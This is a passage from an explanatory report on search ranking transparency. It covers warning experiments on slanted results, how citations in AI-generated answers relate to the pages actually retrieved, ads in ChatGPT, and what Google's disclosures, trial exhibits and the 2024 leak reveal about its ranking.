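People can feel that they understand a ranking better without judging the results any better. Chios and Verberne tested the doughnut chart of query-word weights described in the previous section and small pictures showing where the best passage appeared in each document. Each of 22 volunteers saw results for three queries on an ordinary results page and for three on a page with these additions. They could not open the documents.

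| | Ordinary page | Explained page |
|---|---|---|
| "I can understand why the search engine returned these results" (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| "I can tell which results are useful" (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Share of chosen documents that were relevant | 53% | 59% |
| Share of relevant documents that people chose | 62% | 75% |

Both ratings rose significantly. The improvements in people's choices were not statistically significant, but the study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real benefit. People rated the page with explanations higher for helping them understand the results, even though the chart could not show why one document ranked above another. The pictures may account for some of the increase in ratings, because the study did not test them separately.

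An operator could exploit this gap without writing anything false. In the invented search engine from the previous section, page B came first with a score of 0.72. Suppose the operator owns page D, which scores 0.8 for text match and 0.5 each for links and freshness, for a total of 0.65. If the operator secretly adds 0.1 to the scores of its own pages, D rises to 0.75 and takes first place. A panel could then truthfully state that D contains the search terms, is fairly recent and has links from other sites, while leaving out the bonus that put it first.

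Some searchers would probably welcome such a list. One of the people Juneja and colleagues interviewed wanted "some kind of reassurance from Google or Bing" that a source was trustworthy, and most said that information about a source made its results seem more reliable. Neither they nor Chios and Verberne gave anyone a deliberately empty or misleading explanation, so their studies suggest how such an explanation could raise trust but do not measure its effect. Researchers who want to know whether an explanation improves judgment should therefore include some bad results and check whether the explanation lowers trust in them.

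### Warning people that a ranking is slanted

Epstein and colleagues tested warnings with the same method as the earlier voting experiments. They recruited 3,600 people online in 39 countries, though 86 percent were in the United States and 11 percent in India. Participants read about David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the main rivals in Britain's 2015 election, then explored 30 search results, 15 favouring each candidate.

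The researchers randomly assigned participants to three experiments of 1,200 people each. In each experiment, 400 people saw the pro-Cameron pages first, 400 saw the pro-Miliband pages first, and 400 saw pages that alternated between the two. The first experiment had no warnings. In the second, a banner stated that the ranking was biased and named the candidate it favoured. The third added a label beside each result showing which candidate that page supported. People with the alternating order saw a banner stating that the page did not appear biased.

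The table covers the 800 people in each experiment who saw a slanted ranking. As before, the reported shift is the growth in the favoured candidate's support, not the share of people who changed their minds.

| | No warning | Banner | Banner and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported shift | 39.0% | 22.1% | 13.8% |
| Switched to the favoured candidate | 182 | 120 | 102 |
| Switched away from the favoured candidate | 29 | 32 | 50 |
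| Net gain, as a share of the 800 | 19.1% | 11.0% | 6.5% |
| Showed awareness of the slant | 8.1% | 21.5% | 23.4% |

The banner cut the net gain by more than two fifths, and the banner with labels cut it by two thirds. They may have worked in different ways. People who saw only the banner divided their time between the pages much as people with no warning did, so they may have discounted what they read. People who also saw the labels could tell from them that the first page favouring the other candidate was in 16th place, and they opened it more often and spent longer on it.

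Epstein and colleagues suggest that the warnings also provoked some people into resisting the favoured candidate. The 50 people who switched away are weak evidence of this, because they were only 6 percent of the group. When the order alternated and there was no warning, 10 percent switched to Cameron and 13 percent to Miliband. The warnings seem to have brought people closer to how they would have reacted to a balanced ranking.

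#### Awareness and protection

Fewer than a quarter of participants showed awareness of the slant, even when a banner had announced it. As in the earlier experiments, people counted as aware only if they wrote that the bias had bothered them, so the count may have missed those who accepted the warning, allowed for the bias and were no longer bothered by it.

Without a warning, the shift was 67.9 percent among people who showed awareness and 36.8 percent among the rest. Epstein and colleagues conclude that awareness protects people only when a warning accompanies it, but their figures support this less clearly than they suggest. With the banner, aware people shifted less than the rest (16.7 against 23.6 percent), but with labels they shifted slightly more (15.9 against 13.3 percent), and the margins of error overlap in both cases. The warnings also reduced the shift among people who showed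 no awareness, from 36.8 percent to 23.6 percent with the banner and 13.3 percent with labels.

#### Specific and general warnings

Warnings seem to work better when they are specific. Epstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Ludolph and colleagues in which people saw search results for and against vaccination. A general warning about misleading information had little or no effect unless it came with clear factual information. The labels in the voting experiment led readers directly to the opposing pages, unlike the "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop experiment, which did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence.

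Google used to show fact-checkers' conclusions about disputed claims in its search results. It replaced these with generic entries that leave out the conclusion, according to Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust*. Full Fact is a fact-checking charity that had worked with Google on the system, so it has an interest in the matter. The change removes the kind of detail that seems to make warnings effective.

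### Alternating the order

Epstein and colleagues found that only the alternating order eliminated the effect, and they compare it to an equal-time rule. Among the 400 people who saw this order without a warning, Miliband gained a net 13 votes, or about 3 percent. This result follows partly from the design, because an alternating order has no favoured candidate whose support could grow. It still shows the advantage of correcting the ranking itself, since people did not have to notice, read or believe anything to be protected.

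Alternating results between sides is hard outside a two-candidate race, because someone has to decide how many sides there are and which page belongs to which. If the evidence overwhelmingly supports one side, as it does for the view that vaccines do not cause autism, alternating would slant the selection by promoting weak pages. Even when both sides deserve equal space, whoever picks the pages can choose weak ones for one side.

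### Which designs help with which outcome

Short, accurate descriptions of what a page covers are the best-supported way to help people find relevant pages faster. Background information about a website may help people decide whether to trust it. Neither shows what the search engine left out. People's ratings of how clear or trustworthy a results page seems poorly predict any other outcome.

Specific warnings come closest to getting people to trust the right rankings. They made people rely less on slanted rankings and do not seem to have stopped them from learning from balanced ones. Among the 400 people who saw the alternating order, 91 changed their vote when there was no banner and 83 did when a banner described the page as unbiased. But every warning in these experiments was true, so the results do not show whether people would resist a false warning about a fair ranking or see through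 a false assurance about a slanted one. They also do not show whether the protection lasts once the warnings stop.

None of these designs let searchers reliably detect manipulation themselves. The warnings worked because the researchers had created the slant and knew its direction. An operator that slants its own results has no reason to disclose it, so Epstein and colleagues propose a browser extension that would measure bias independently and add the warnings. They also cite a study in which people trained to identify biased language were right less than 60 percent of the time. An extension that was no more accurate would often mislabel pages, and it could assess only the pages the search engine returned.

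## What do the citations in an AI-written answer show about how sources were chosen?

An AI-written answer to a search usually comes with links. These citations show where parts of the answer came from, or at least where a reader can check them. They don't show which other pages the system found or why it left them out.

### From question to citation

A language model can answer many questions from its training, so generative search often starts with a choice about whether to search at all. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports that 20 of 80 real prompts led ChatGPT to run searches that the researcher could observe, producing 42 separate queries. ChatGPT ran searches for 18 of the 23 commercial prompts but only 2 of the 55 informational ones. These rates may not be typical, because the sample was small and exploratory and Tannenbaum works for a company that measures how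 often AI answers mention brands.

After running its queries, the model may open some of the pages it finds and look for particular passages in them before it writes the answer. OpenAI's developer documentation describes these steps and explains which records of them developers can request. It covers the programming interface, not the ChatGPT app.

| Step | What the finished answer shows | What a developer can obtain from OpenAI |
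|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to search | Citations suggest a search, but their absence proves little | A record of each search |
| Write queries | Nothing | Usually the queries |
| Retrieve pages | Only the pages it cites | A list of all the pages retrieved |
| Open pages and search within them | Nothing | A record of these actions, for some models |
| Use material from the pages | The wording, which a reader can compare with the cited pages | The same |
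| Cite pages | Links | Links and their positions in the text |
| Leave pages out of the retrieved set | Nothing | Nothing |

OpenAI says the list of retrieved pages is often longer than the list of citations. xAI, which makes the Grok models, similarly distinguishes citations in the text from a list of sources encountered during the search.

### Supported sentences and slanted sources

A citation supports a sentence if the linked page backs up what the sentence says. An answer can have citations that support its sentences even if the system chose its sources unfairly.

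Suppose that a system retrieves 20 competent reviews comparing two laptops. Fifteen prefer laptop X and five prefer laptop Y. The answer recommends Y, describes its strengths accurately and cites three of the five reviews that prefer it. Every sentence passes a test of citation support, although most of the reviewers disagreed with the recommendation. If the system had drawn three reviews at random, the chance of getting three that prefer Y would have been

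(5/20) × (4/19) × (3/18) = 1/114

That is a good reason to ask how the system picked those three reviews, though it doesn't prove the selection was slanted, since they might have been the most thorough. A searcher who sees only the three links has no reason to question how they were picked.

Real answers sometimes fail the easier test too. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 audit of four generative search engines in which citations fully supported only 51.5 percent of statements, though those engines have since changed a great deal. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent failure. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, a Google AI Overview declared Paul the winner. Only one of the several sources it cited, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said that he had won.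 A reader could have discovered this by opening the links, whereas checking the three laptop reviews would not have revealed the other 17.

### Pages visited but not cited

Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, compared the pages that 11 models visited with the pages they cited in 13,929 answers to real users' questions. The answers date from March and April 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones studied.

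| | OpenAI's GPT-4o | Google's Gemini | Perplexity's Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median pages visited, according to the logs | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Answers with no page visit in the logs | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |

GPT-4o appears to cite nearly every page it read, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had removed most of the uncited pages from the logs. Seven percent of GPT-4o's citations pointed to pages missing from its own logs, so evidently either the logs were incomplete or the model was citing pages from memory. OpenAI's documentation now promises developers the complete list of pages the model read, but outsiders would still have to trust the company that the list is complete.

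Gemini's 92 percent figure also needs careful interpretation, because Strauss and colleagues counted only links in the text that Google's programming interface returned. When other researchers later collected answers through the public websites, Gemini cited about seven sources per answer.

Strauss and colleagues compared pairs of models on the same question and estimated that ten additional page visits came with 1.9 to 4.5 additional citations, depending on the model. Models from the same company differed more from one another than the companies' averages did, which suggests that much of the variation between models comes from design choices.

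Strauss and colleagues call the gap exploitation because publishers get no credit for pages that the systems use. The gap also matters to searchers because an uncited page might contradict the answer. The researchers did not examine whether any did. They also treated every page in the logs as relevant, although some may have only repeated what a cited page said.

### How much the sources differ between systems

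Grossman and colleagues sent 11,500 queries to Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini in December 2025 and compared the sources for the 7,439 queries on which all three returned some. They measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of pages that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The average similarity between the lists of sources was 0.18 for Google Search and AI Overviews, 0.16 for Google Search and Gemini, and 0.11 for AI Overviews and Gemini. Each system returned about nine sources, so a similarity of 0.18 means that two systems had roughly three pages in common. Chance variation explains only part of the difference between systems, since the sources in AI Overviews had a similarity of 0.66 when the same query was run twice.

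These low figures don't show that any of the three selections is slanted. Many questions have far more than nine good pages to choose from, so two reasonable systems can easily pick different ones. Grossman and colleagues also compared Google with Bing, using a measure that gives more weight to the top of each list. Google's ordinary results had less in common with Bing's (0.14) than with AI Overviews (0.23). The low figures do show that a searcher can't treat an AI Overview's sources as a summary of the results beneath it. Huang and colleagues report that Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found the same in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, using 55,393 trending queries. Nearly 30 percent of the websites that AI Overviews cited never appeared in the corresponding organic results.

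The kinds of sources are more informative than the overlap. Both AI Overviews and Gemini drew less on government and educational sites than Google Search did, and more on Google's own properties, especially YouTube. The top source came from one of the 1,000 most popular websites for 53 percent of queries in Google Search, 40 percent in AI Overviews and 33 percent in Gemini. Using less popular sites may help small publishers, and it doesn't necessarily mean the sources are bad. For questions about politicians, 10.6 percent of the rated sources in Google Search had questionable credibility, compared with 11.4 percent in AI Overviews and 15.0 percent in Gemini.

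Some sources are missing from AI-written answers because their publishers opted out. Gemini never cited the BBC, Reuters, the New York Times or 18 other popular publishers, all of which had told Google, through a setting on their websites, not to use their pages for Gemini. Someone who reads Gemini's answer to a question about the news cannot tell from it that these sources were unavailable. Google says that the setting does not affect AI Overviews, but AI Overviews also cited sites with this setting less often than Google Search did.

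#### Baidu and Google

Two systems can also give similar answers while citing different websites. For *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) translated 500 English search queries into Chinese and submitted both versions to Google and to Baidu, the Chinese search engine. They collected the answers from Milan in June and July 2026. Baidu produced an AI overview for 82 percent of the Chinese queries and Google for 98 percent.

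A language model scored Baidu's and Google's Chinese answers as usually similar in meaning, but the websites cited in them had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.032. That figure exaggerates the difference, because Baidu cited a much smaller range of sites. The published counts imply 443 for Baidu and 2,843 for Google, so the Jaccard similarity could not have exceeded 0.16 even if Google had cited every site that Baidu did. Of Baidu's 443 sites, 103, or 23 percent, also appeared in Google's answers. The similarity in meaning is also uncertain, because the model processed only the beginning of longer texts and a high score doesn't mean that two answers agree on every fact.

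One site received 27 percent of Baidu's citations, whereas Google's most cited site in Chinese received 7 percent. Three of Baidu's own services were among the sites it cited most. An operator can therefore favour its own pages without making its answers noticeably different from a competitor's, and a reader who judges only the text will miss it. Whether Baidu's choices were biased depends on how good the alternatives were, which Li and colleagues did not assess.

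### How much of each source reaches the answer

A list of citations can also look more varied than the material behind the answer. Huang and colleagues ran 11,000 real search queries through several systems, including Google's AI Overviews and GPT-4o-mini with web search. They split a sample of the answers into individual factual statements, about 15 or 16 per answer. They then downloaded the cited pages, cut them into passages of roughly 100 words, and had a language model estimate how likely each passage was to support each statement. A page had high coverage if it supported many statements.

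In AI Overviews, social media and forum pages had coverage 22 percentage points below the average for the sources cited alongside them. Pages with a negative tone were 14 points below average, while Wikipedia was 5 points above. So an overview may list a Reddit discussion of a product's faults while taking most of its content from elsewhere. This mismatch hardly arose with GPT-4o-mini, because only 0.1 percent of its citations were to social media.

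Low coverage may be reasonable if a forum thread is unreliable or repeats other pages. It may also be partly due to the scoring method. Huang and colleagues scored each page by its best-matching passage, which favours long pages because they have more passages to match. When they averaged over all the passages, the disadvantage of short pages in AI Overviews shrank from 22 points to 1. They did not report the same check for forums, whose pages are often short.

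The answers' wording can also hide disagreement. Tentative words such as "perhaps" made up 2.5 percent of the text when GPT-4o-mini answered without searching, 1.5 percent when it searched, and 1.0 percent in AI Overviews. Huang and colleagues suggest the answers sound more certain than their sources warrant, but they did not measure how tentative the sources were.

### Sources written by AI

Several citations give weaker support than they seem to if software mass-produced the cited pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through their public websites. The systems cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them, and Pangram, an AI-text detector, classified about 16 percent of those as AI-generated. The share was 28 percent for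 Copilot, 15 percent for Gemini, 9 percent for Perplexity and 7 percent for ChatGPT.

Allaham and Diakopoulos treat 16 percent as a minimum because Pangram misses some AI-generated text. In their tests, it missed 31 percent of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing such material, and it flagged none of 200 texts written by people. But the researchers could not read 27 percent of the cited pages, many of which were PDFs or images. If people had written all the unread pages, the flagged share would fall to about 12 percent.

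AI-generated pages can be accurate, and the study did not check whether these were. The concern is that readers cannot tell from a link how a page was made, and that publishers can now produce pages in order to be cited.

### Undisclosed ties and marked advertisements

A cited page can also have a financial connection to the product it praises. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that recommends a product based on a review by an affiliate who earns money by promoting it. The review may contain exactly what the answer attributes to it, so the citation passes a check of whether the source supports the claim. Readers are misled only because they take the review for an independent opinion.

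Zhou and colleagues propose four conditions for identifying such an omission:

1. The source has a relationship with the product or company in question.
2. The answer adopts the source's claim.
3. The relationship matters to how a reader should interpret the claim.
4. The answer does not disclose the relationship.

All four conditions must hold. A manufacturer's own page is a proper source for a laptop's weight if readers can tell who wrote it. If an auditor can't establish one of the conditions, the case stays unresolved, because failing to find a payment does not show that a reviewer is independent. Zhou and colleagues tested their rule only on invented records, so they don't know how common these omissions are or how reliably people could spot them.

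Tannenbaum's larger dataset, with 34,960 observations of GPT and Gemini, shows that recommendations can be closely associated with citations of a brand's own website. When neither the brand nor its site appeared in the visible search process, GPT mentioned the brand in 2.8 percent of answers and Gemini in 3.8 percent. When the answer cited the brand's site, even though no search query had named the brand, the rates were 49.0 and 58.4 percent. The citation may not have caused the mention, since a model that already favours a brand may be more likely to cite its site. Readers can recognise a company's own web address, but not an affiliate's, which looks like any other.

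Advertising labels address a different problem from citations. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and has since extended them to some other countries. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, they may appear below answers for adults on its Free and Go plans, but not beside conversations on sensitive topics such as health or politics. OpenAI is also testing them during image generation. It chooses ads partly by relevance to the conversation and partly by advertisers' bids. Each ad shows the advertiser's name and logo, and users can open a menu to see why it was shown to them.

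In its launch announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promised to label ads as sponsored and separate them visually from the answer. A trade website's report, *ChatGPT Ads* (2026), says that OpenAI had shortened the label from "Sponsored" to "Ad" by June 2026. OpenAI also states that ads run on separate systems and don't influence answers, but users cannot verify this from the page. Even if the separation is complete, the label marks only what an advertiser paid OpenAI to show, so it does not reveal whether a manufacturer paid a reviewer whose page the answer cites.

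### What readers do with the sources

Most readers rarely open citations. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which people clicked a source inside Google's AI summary in only 1 percent of visits. Huang and colleagues also ran two experiments to test whether a better layout would encourage more checking.

*Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) reports an experiment in which 394 Americans researched a disputed policy question with a chatbot and wrote a short essay. One group saw no sources. The others saw them in a list they had to expand, in cards that appeared when they moved the pointer over a citation, in a list below each answer, or in a sidebar level with the relevant text. People moved the pointer over sources about 25 times on average when the list or sidebar was permanently visible, compared with about four or five times in the other two layouts.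 Some of these movements may have been accidental, because the permanently visible sources took up more of the screen. Clicks were rare in every layout, ranging from 0.32 per person with the pop-up cards to 0.85 with the expandable list. The pop-up cards may have told people enough that they saw no need to open the page.

The sidebar also increased participants' agreement with the claims about their topic, but this effect was barely statistically significant, and He and Liu tested many others at the same time. If the result holds up, sources can make an answer more persuasive to people who never read them.

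In *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), 372 participants did a similar task with the four layouts but had to cite at least four sources in their essays. They still spent an average of only 23 to 69 seconds reading the original pages, depending on the layout, in sessions that typically lasted 23 minutes. The layout had no detectable effect on how transparent or trustworthy they found the chatbot.

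The sidebar did affect the essays, which a language model graded for critical thinking. Compared with the expandable list, it lowered the overall score by 0.36 points but added back about 0.02 for each citation the chatbot showed. On these rounded figures, the sidebar raised scores once there were more than about 18 citations, and participants saw an average of about 26 over the whole conversation. He and Liu suggest that a sidebar splits people's attention when there are few sources but helps them keep track when there are many.

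Neither experiment used a deliberately slanted set of sources. The results show how layouts change reading and writing, but not whether any layout helps people notice that a system has left out the other side.

### Showing the whole trace

Strauss and colleagues want operators to publish a retrieval trace, a record of each step from the query to the citations. Each page in the trace would have a permanent identifier and the system's relevance score. An outsider could then list all the pages the model received and check which ones it cited and which highly rated ones it didn't. Software that monitors programs can already record this information, so the main obstacle is persuading operators to release it in a common format. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that companies may hesitate without protection from legal liability.

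In the laptop example, a trace would show the 17 uncited reviews, including the 15 that preferred X. But like an explanation of a ranking, it would leave out anything the system never retrieved. If the system had retrieved only reviews that preferred Y, the trace would show 20 reviews in agreement, and the answer would look better supported than it did with three links. The relevance scores would not reveal the problem, because the operator's system assigns them. An operator could also leave pages out of the trace, as OpenAI seems to have done with its logs in 2025.

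For searchers, the larger problem is limited attention. Allaham and Diakopoulos found that ChatGPT cited an average of 14.7 sources per answer. At one minute each, checking them would take about 15 minutes, and reading a full trace would take longer. Current designs show less by default. The AI Overviews that Grossman and colleagues studied displayed three sources and put the rest behind a "Show all" button, which few people are likely to press if they rarely open the first three.

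A reader could take in a short summary within seconds. For the laptop answer, it could state that the system read 20 reviews, that 15 of the reviewers preferred X, and that the answer cited three of the other five reviews. But someone has to decide which laptop each reviewer preferred, and if the operator does so, the summary is only as trustworthy as the operator. Researchers, journalists and competitors could use the full trace to check the summary on behalf of searchers who will never open the trace themselves.

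## What have operators revealed about their ranking, and how complete was it?

A disclosure is a general statement of how a system selects and ranks results for every query, whereas an explanation or a retrieval trace covers a single search. Google has published disclosures for years, and outsiders can now compare them with internal documents. The US antitrust case made many of these documents public from 2023, and a publishing mistake in 2024 exposed about 2,500 more pages.

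### What Google volunteers

*Automatically generating and ranking results*, Google's main public account of its ranking, groups the signals under five headings: the meaning of the query, the relevance, quality and usability of the content, and the searcher's context. It gives an example or two for each. A page may be more relevant if its headings contain the searcher's words, and links from prominent websites are generally a good sign. Google doesn't give the signals' weights but says they vary with the query.

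Google devotes one short paragraph to clicks, saying that it uses "aggregated and anonymised interaction data" to judge relevance and turns the data into signals that help its machine-learned systems. Google also states that it never manipulates results to favour a political ideology and that nobody can pay for a better organic position. A list of what goes into the ranking can't confirm either claim, because both are about what the ranking leaves out.

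Google publishes the guidelines it gives the people who rate its results. According to Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing*, these raters judge how well a page meets a search request and how expert, authoritative and trustworthy its content is. In 2023 Google ran 719,326 quality tests, 124,942 comparisons in which raters chose between two sets of results, and 16,871 experiments on live users. It launched 4,781 changes that year, or about 13 a day, so a detailed account of the ranking would soon be out of date.

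It is easier to check a ranking against the guidelines than against the list of signals, since anyone can grade ten results by the same standard. This check would catch a ranking that put poor pages first, but it would probably miss favouritism if all ten pages were good and favoured the same seller.

### What the trial brought out

Eric Lehman worked on Google's search ranking for about 17 years. In *Ranking*, a set of slides from a December 2016 staff meeting that became a trial exhibit, Lehman (2023) told colleagues, "We do not understand documents. We fake it." He said Google recorded how people reacted to a document and took the document to be good if they responded well. He called this account "grossly simplified" and added that the method failed when a document was new, recently changed or rarely shown.

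A presentation that Lehman wrote for Google in 2017 includes a diagram in which a query goes in, scoring systems process it and results come out. In a note, Lehman calls this picture "not false, just incomplete", and so incomplete that a search engine built that way wouldn't work well. The diagram leaves out the information that flows from users back to Google. By showing ten blue links, Google implicitly asks the searcher which result is best, and the searcher answers by clicking. Google's public account is incomplete in much the same way, because it is mostly about the contents of pages.

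The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Public Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 7* (2023) records Lehman explaining the slides under oath that September as a government witness. He had left Google the year before, but his wife worked at YouTube and received Google stock. One of his presentations compared about a million scores from raters with about 100 billion clicks. With that many clicks, Google can learn that people who search for "cat" also choose pages that mention only kittens. The raters' scores would contain too few such cases to show this.

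Lehman also warned against reading too much into the slides. He had told Google's logging team in 2020 that learning from logs was "the main mechanism behind ranking", but he was trying to cheer up people stuck at home in the pandemic. An important machine learning system introduced later used no click data, so the 2016 slogan describes Google's technology today poorly. But clicks still play a large role. A court document quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* describes Google using user data at every step, from choosing which sites to crawl to testing changes.

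### What Google said about clicks

Google's *Ranking for Research*, a 2018 presentation for company researchers, told them to discuss the use of clicks only with people who needed to know. It added: "Google has a public position. It is debatable. But please don't craft your own."

Lehman told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that Google said it used clicks to evaluate its search systems, but tried to avoid confirming that it used them to rank results. Staff might mention how hard clicks are to use in ranking, without denying that Google used them. The purpose was to avoid encouraging people who wanted to manipulate the results. Lehman conceded that "pretty much everybody" already knew, and that attacks on the click data were already under way. So the policy can't have hidden much from determined manipulators, and it probably misled people who took Google at its word.

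Some operator statements rejected claims about ranking instead of avoiding the subject. *Secrets from the Algorithm* (King, 2024) quotes Gary Illyes of Google saying that "using clicks directly in ranking would be a mistake". Illyes later dismissed theories about click rates and time spent on a page as "generally made up crap".

Google says it had disclosed the practice all along. Danny Sullivan, then its public liaison for search, said in November 2023 that "of course" Google used interaction signals. According to Search Engine Roundtable (2023), he pointed to the sentence on Google's website and to a statement from 2019. Anyone who found that sentence would have known that clicks played some part in ranking, but would hardly have guessed how. In testimony quoted in Search Engine Land's *The ABCs of Google ranking signals*, Lehman described Navboost, the main click system, as "just a big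 table" of how many clicks each document had received for each query. Navboost isn't a machine learning system, but the sentence on Google's website mentions only machine-learned ones.

Google's account of its raters is also incomplete. Google says that their ratings "do not directly impact ranking", but Search Engine Roundtable (2025) reports from a court document that one ranking model, RankEmbed BERT, learns from 70 days of search logs and from raters' scores. According to notes of a call between the engineer HJ Kim and Google's own lawyers and expert, which the U.S. Department of Justice released as a trial exhibit, Google fits most of its signals statistically, using page content, clicks and raters' labels. Google's statement can still be true, since a low rating doesn't directly lower the page that received it but helps to teach a model which kinds of page to rank lower. A reader who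 overlooks the word "directly" would wrongly conclude that ratings don't affect ranking.

### The 2024 leak

In March 2024 Google accidentally published internal documentation for its Content Warehouse system in a public code repository. It removed the files on 7 May, but an outside service had already copied them. Erfan Azimi, who works in search engine optimisation, showed the files to Rand Fishkin, co-founder of the market research company SparkToro. Fishkin wrote about them in *An Anonymous Source Shared Thousands of Leaked Google Search API Documents* (2024) and asked Mike King, a search consultant, to analyse them. Both had reasons to welcome the material. Fishkin, for example, had argued for years that clicks affected rankings, and Google's staff had ridiculed him for it.

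The documentation lists 14,014 attributes, which are named fields where Google's systems can store data. The table compares four attributes or groups of attributes with earlier statements by Google's staff that King collected.

| Earlier statement | Leaked attribute | Evidence from the antitrust case |
|---|---|---|
| Using clicks directly in ranking would be a mistake | Good, bad and "last longest" clicks | Testimony about Navboost |
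| Google doesn't use Chrome data in ranking | Views of a site in Chrome, Google's browser | Kim described a popularity signal that uses Chrome data |
| Google has no website authority score | "siteAuthority", applied in the quality score | Kim said that quality depends largely on the site |
| There is no "sandbox" that holds back new sites | "hostAge", used to "sandbox fresh spam" | None in these exhibits |

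The evidence is strongest for Google's use of clicks and Chrome data, because its own engineers described this separately from the leak. Google's denial of an authority score may have been a play on words. "Domain Authority" is a measure sold by Moz, a company Fishkin co-founded, and Google could truthfully deny using it. John Mueller's broader denial of any "website authority score" is harder to defend.

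King overstates the evidence for the sandbox. The attribute's description concerns new spam, so it doesn't show that every new website has to wait before it can rank.

Google confirmed that the leaked search documents were real. In MediaPost's *Google Says Leaked Search Docs Are Real, But Cautions Industry On Context*, a spokesperson warned against assumptions based on "out-of-context, outdated, or incomplete information". The warning was fair, but only Google could supply the missing context, and it declined to discuss specifics.

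Some widely repeated claims come partly from outside the documentation. Azimi told Fishkin that Google had used whitelists for searches about Covid-19 and elections. Gandhi, writing for the economics website ProMarket, says the leak revealed this and cites fields named "isCovidLocalAuthority" and "isElectionAuthority". The names suggest that Google labelled certain sites as authorities, but they don't show how it chose those sites or how much the label helped them.

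### Why a list of attributes is not a ranking formula

Many of the attributes belong to YouTube, Google Books or an internal calendar and have nothing to do with web ranking. Nayak's more recent figure for raw signals was "over 100". If the true number is near 100 and each signal uses one attribute, fewer than 1 in 100 of the listed attributes would be used for ranking.

An attribute can also be listed without being in use. Google's documentation marks one click field as "not being populated for the current format", and another field in its list of quality signals is for experiments. Many descriptions refer to pages on Google's internal network that outsiders can't open.

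Even a complete list of signals wouldn't be enough to work out the order of results, because the order also depends on how the signals are weighted. In the invented search engine described earlier, page B ranked above page A by 0.72 to 0.61, with weights of 0.5 for text match, 0.3 for links and 0.2 for freshness. If the operator changes the weights to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, A ranks first by 0.78 to 0.65, although a leaked list of attributes would be identical in both cases.

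The weights aren't enough either, because a ranking system usually transforms each measurement before weighting it. Kim described engineers passing data through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, and choosing the threshold at which it rises. One such curve is

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − t)))

where x is the measurement, t is the threshold and k sets the steepness. Suppose that x is the number of links to a page and k is 0.02. A page with 100 links gets 0.73 if the threshold is 50, and almost nothing (0.0003) if it is 500. According to the U.S. Department of Justice exhibit on Kim's call, the leaked documents don't contain these curves and thresholds.

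Kim thought that Google's click logs, unlike the documents, would probably reveal the details. Nayak went further in a similar call, according to notes that the U.S. Department of Justice released, and said that hundreds of queries with their results would be enough to approximate certain signals. Google was resisting an order to share data at the time, so both had a reason to stress how easily rivals could copy its system. Still, their reasoning is sound, because examples of a system's outputs for known inputs can reveal weights that a list of its signals leaves out.

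### Code that anyone can read

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, has disclosed more about how its ranking works than Google has. Its "For You" feed selects posts much as a search engine selects results, except that the user types no query. In March 2023 the company published much of the feed's source code. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*, an accompanying post by its engineers, describes a system that gathers about 1,500 candidates from hundreds of millions of posts and ranks them with a neural network of about 48 million parameters.

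The network estimates the probability that a user will react to a post in each of several ways. The feed then adds these up:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here each p is the probability of one reaction and each w is its weight. Twitter published these weights in April 2023. A like counted 0.5, a reply 13.5 and a report to moderators −369. Suppose one post has a 10 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply, which gives it a score of 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185. A second post with a 20 percent chance of a like and a 0.2 percent chance of a reply scores 0.127. Outsiders could see from the weights that the feed favored posts that provoke replies over posts that people merely like.

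By default, Twitter's published code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Readers of the code also found labels marking whether an author was Elon Musk (the company's owner), a Democrat or a Republican. Twitter engineers said the labels served only to measure the effects of changes, and deleted them. Nobody outside the company could check that explanation against the software running on its servers.

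Twitter withheld the ranking network's trained parameters and training data, along with code for advertising and for parts of its safety filtering. Outsiders knew how much weight a post's score gave to the predicted probability of a reply, but they couldn't calculate that probability without the parameters, so they couldn't recompute the score of any real post.

X's newer release, from January 2026, is shorter and in some ways less informative. Its introductory notes describe a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, which was adapted from xAI's Grok and predicts each reaction from the user's past behaviour. X says in the notes that it has removed every hand-engineered feature. The formula still adds up weighted probabilities, but the code published that January omitted the trained parameters and the values of the weights. The code shows where a filter removes spam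 or violent posts, but not the full rules for identifying them.

The change shows why code reveals less about ranking when a learned model replaces written rules. In 2023 a programmer could find the line that favoured paying subscribers. A learned model might favour the same people because their posts attracted more replies in its training data, and no line of code would mention them. The code for such a model mostly describes how to multiply large tables of numbers, and it would look the same whether the model had learned to favour one party, the other or neither. Releasing the trained parameters would let researchers feed in test posts and compare the predictions, though they would still need realistic user histories to do this well.

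### Seeing a system and understanding it

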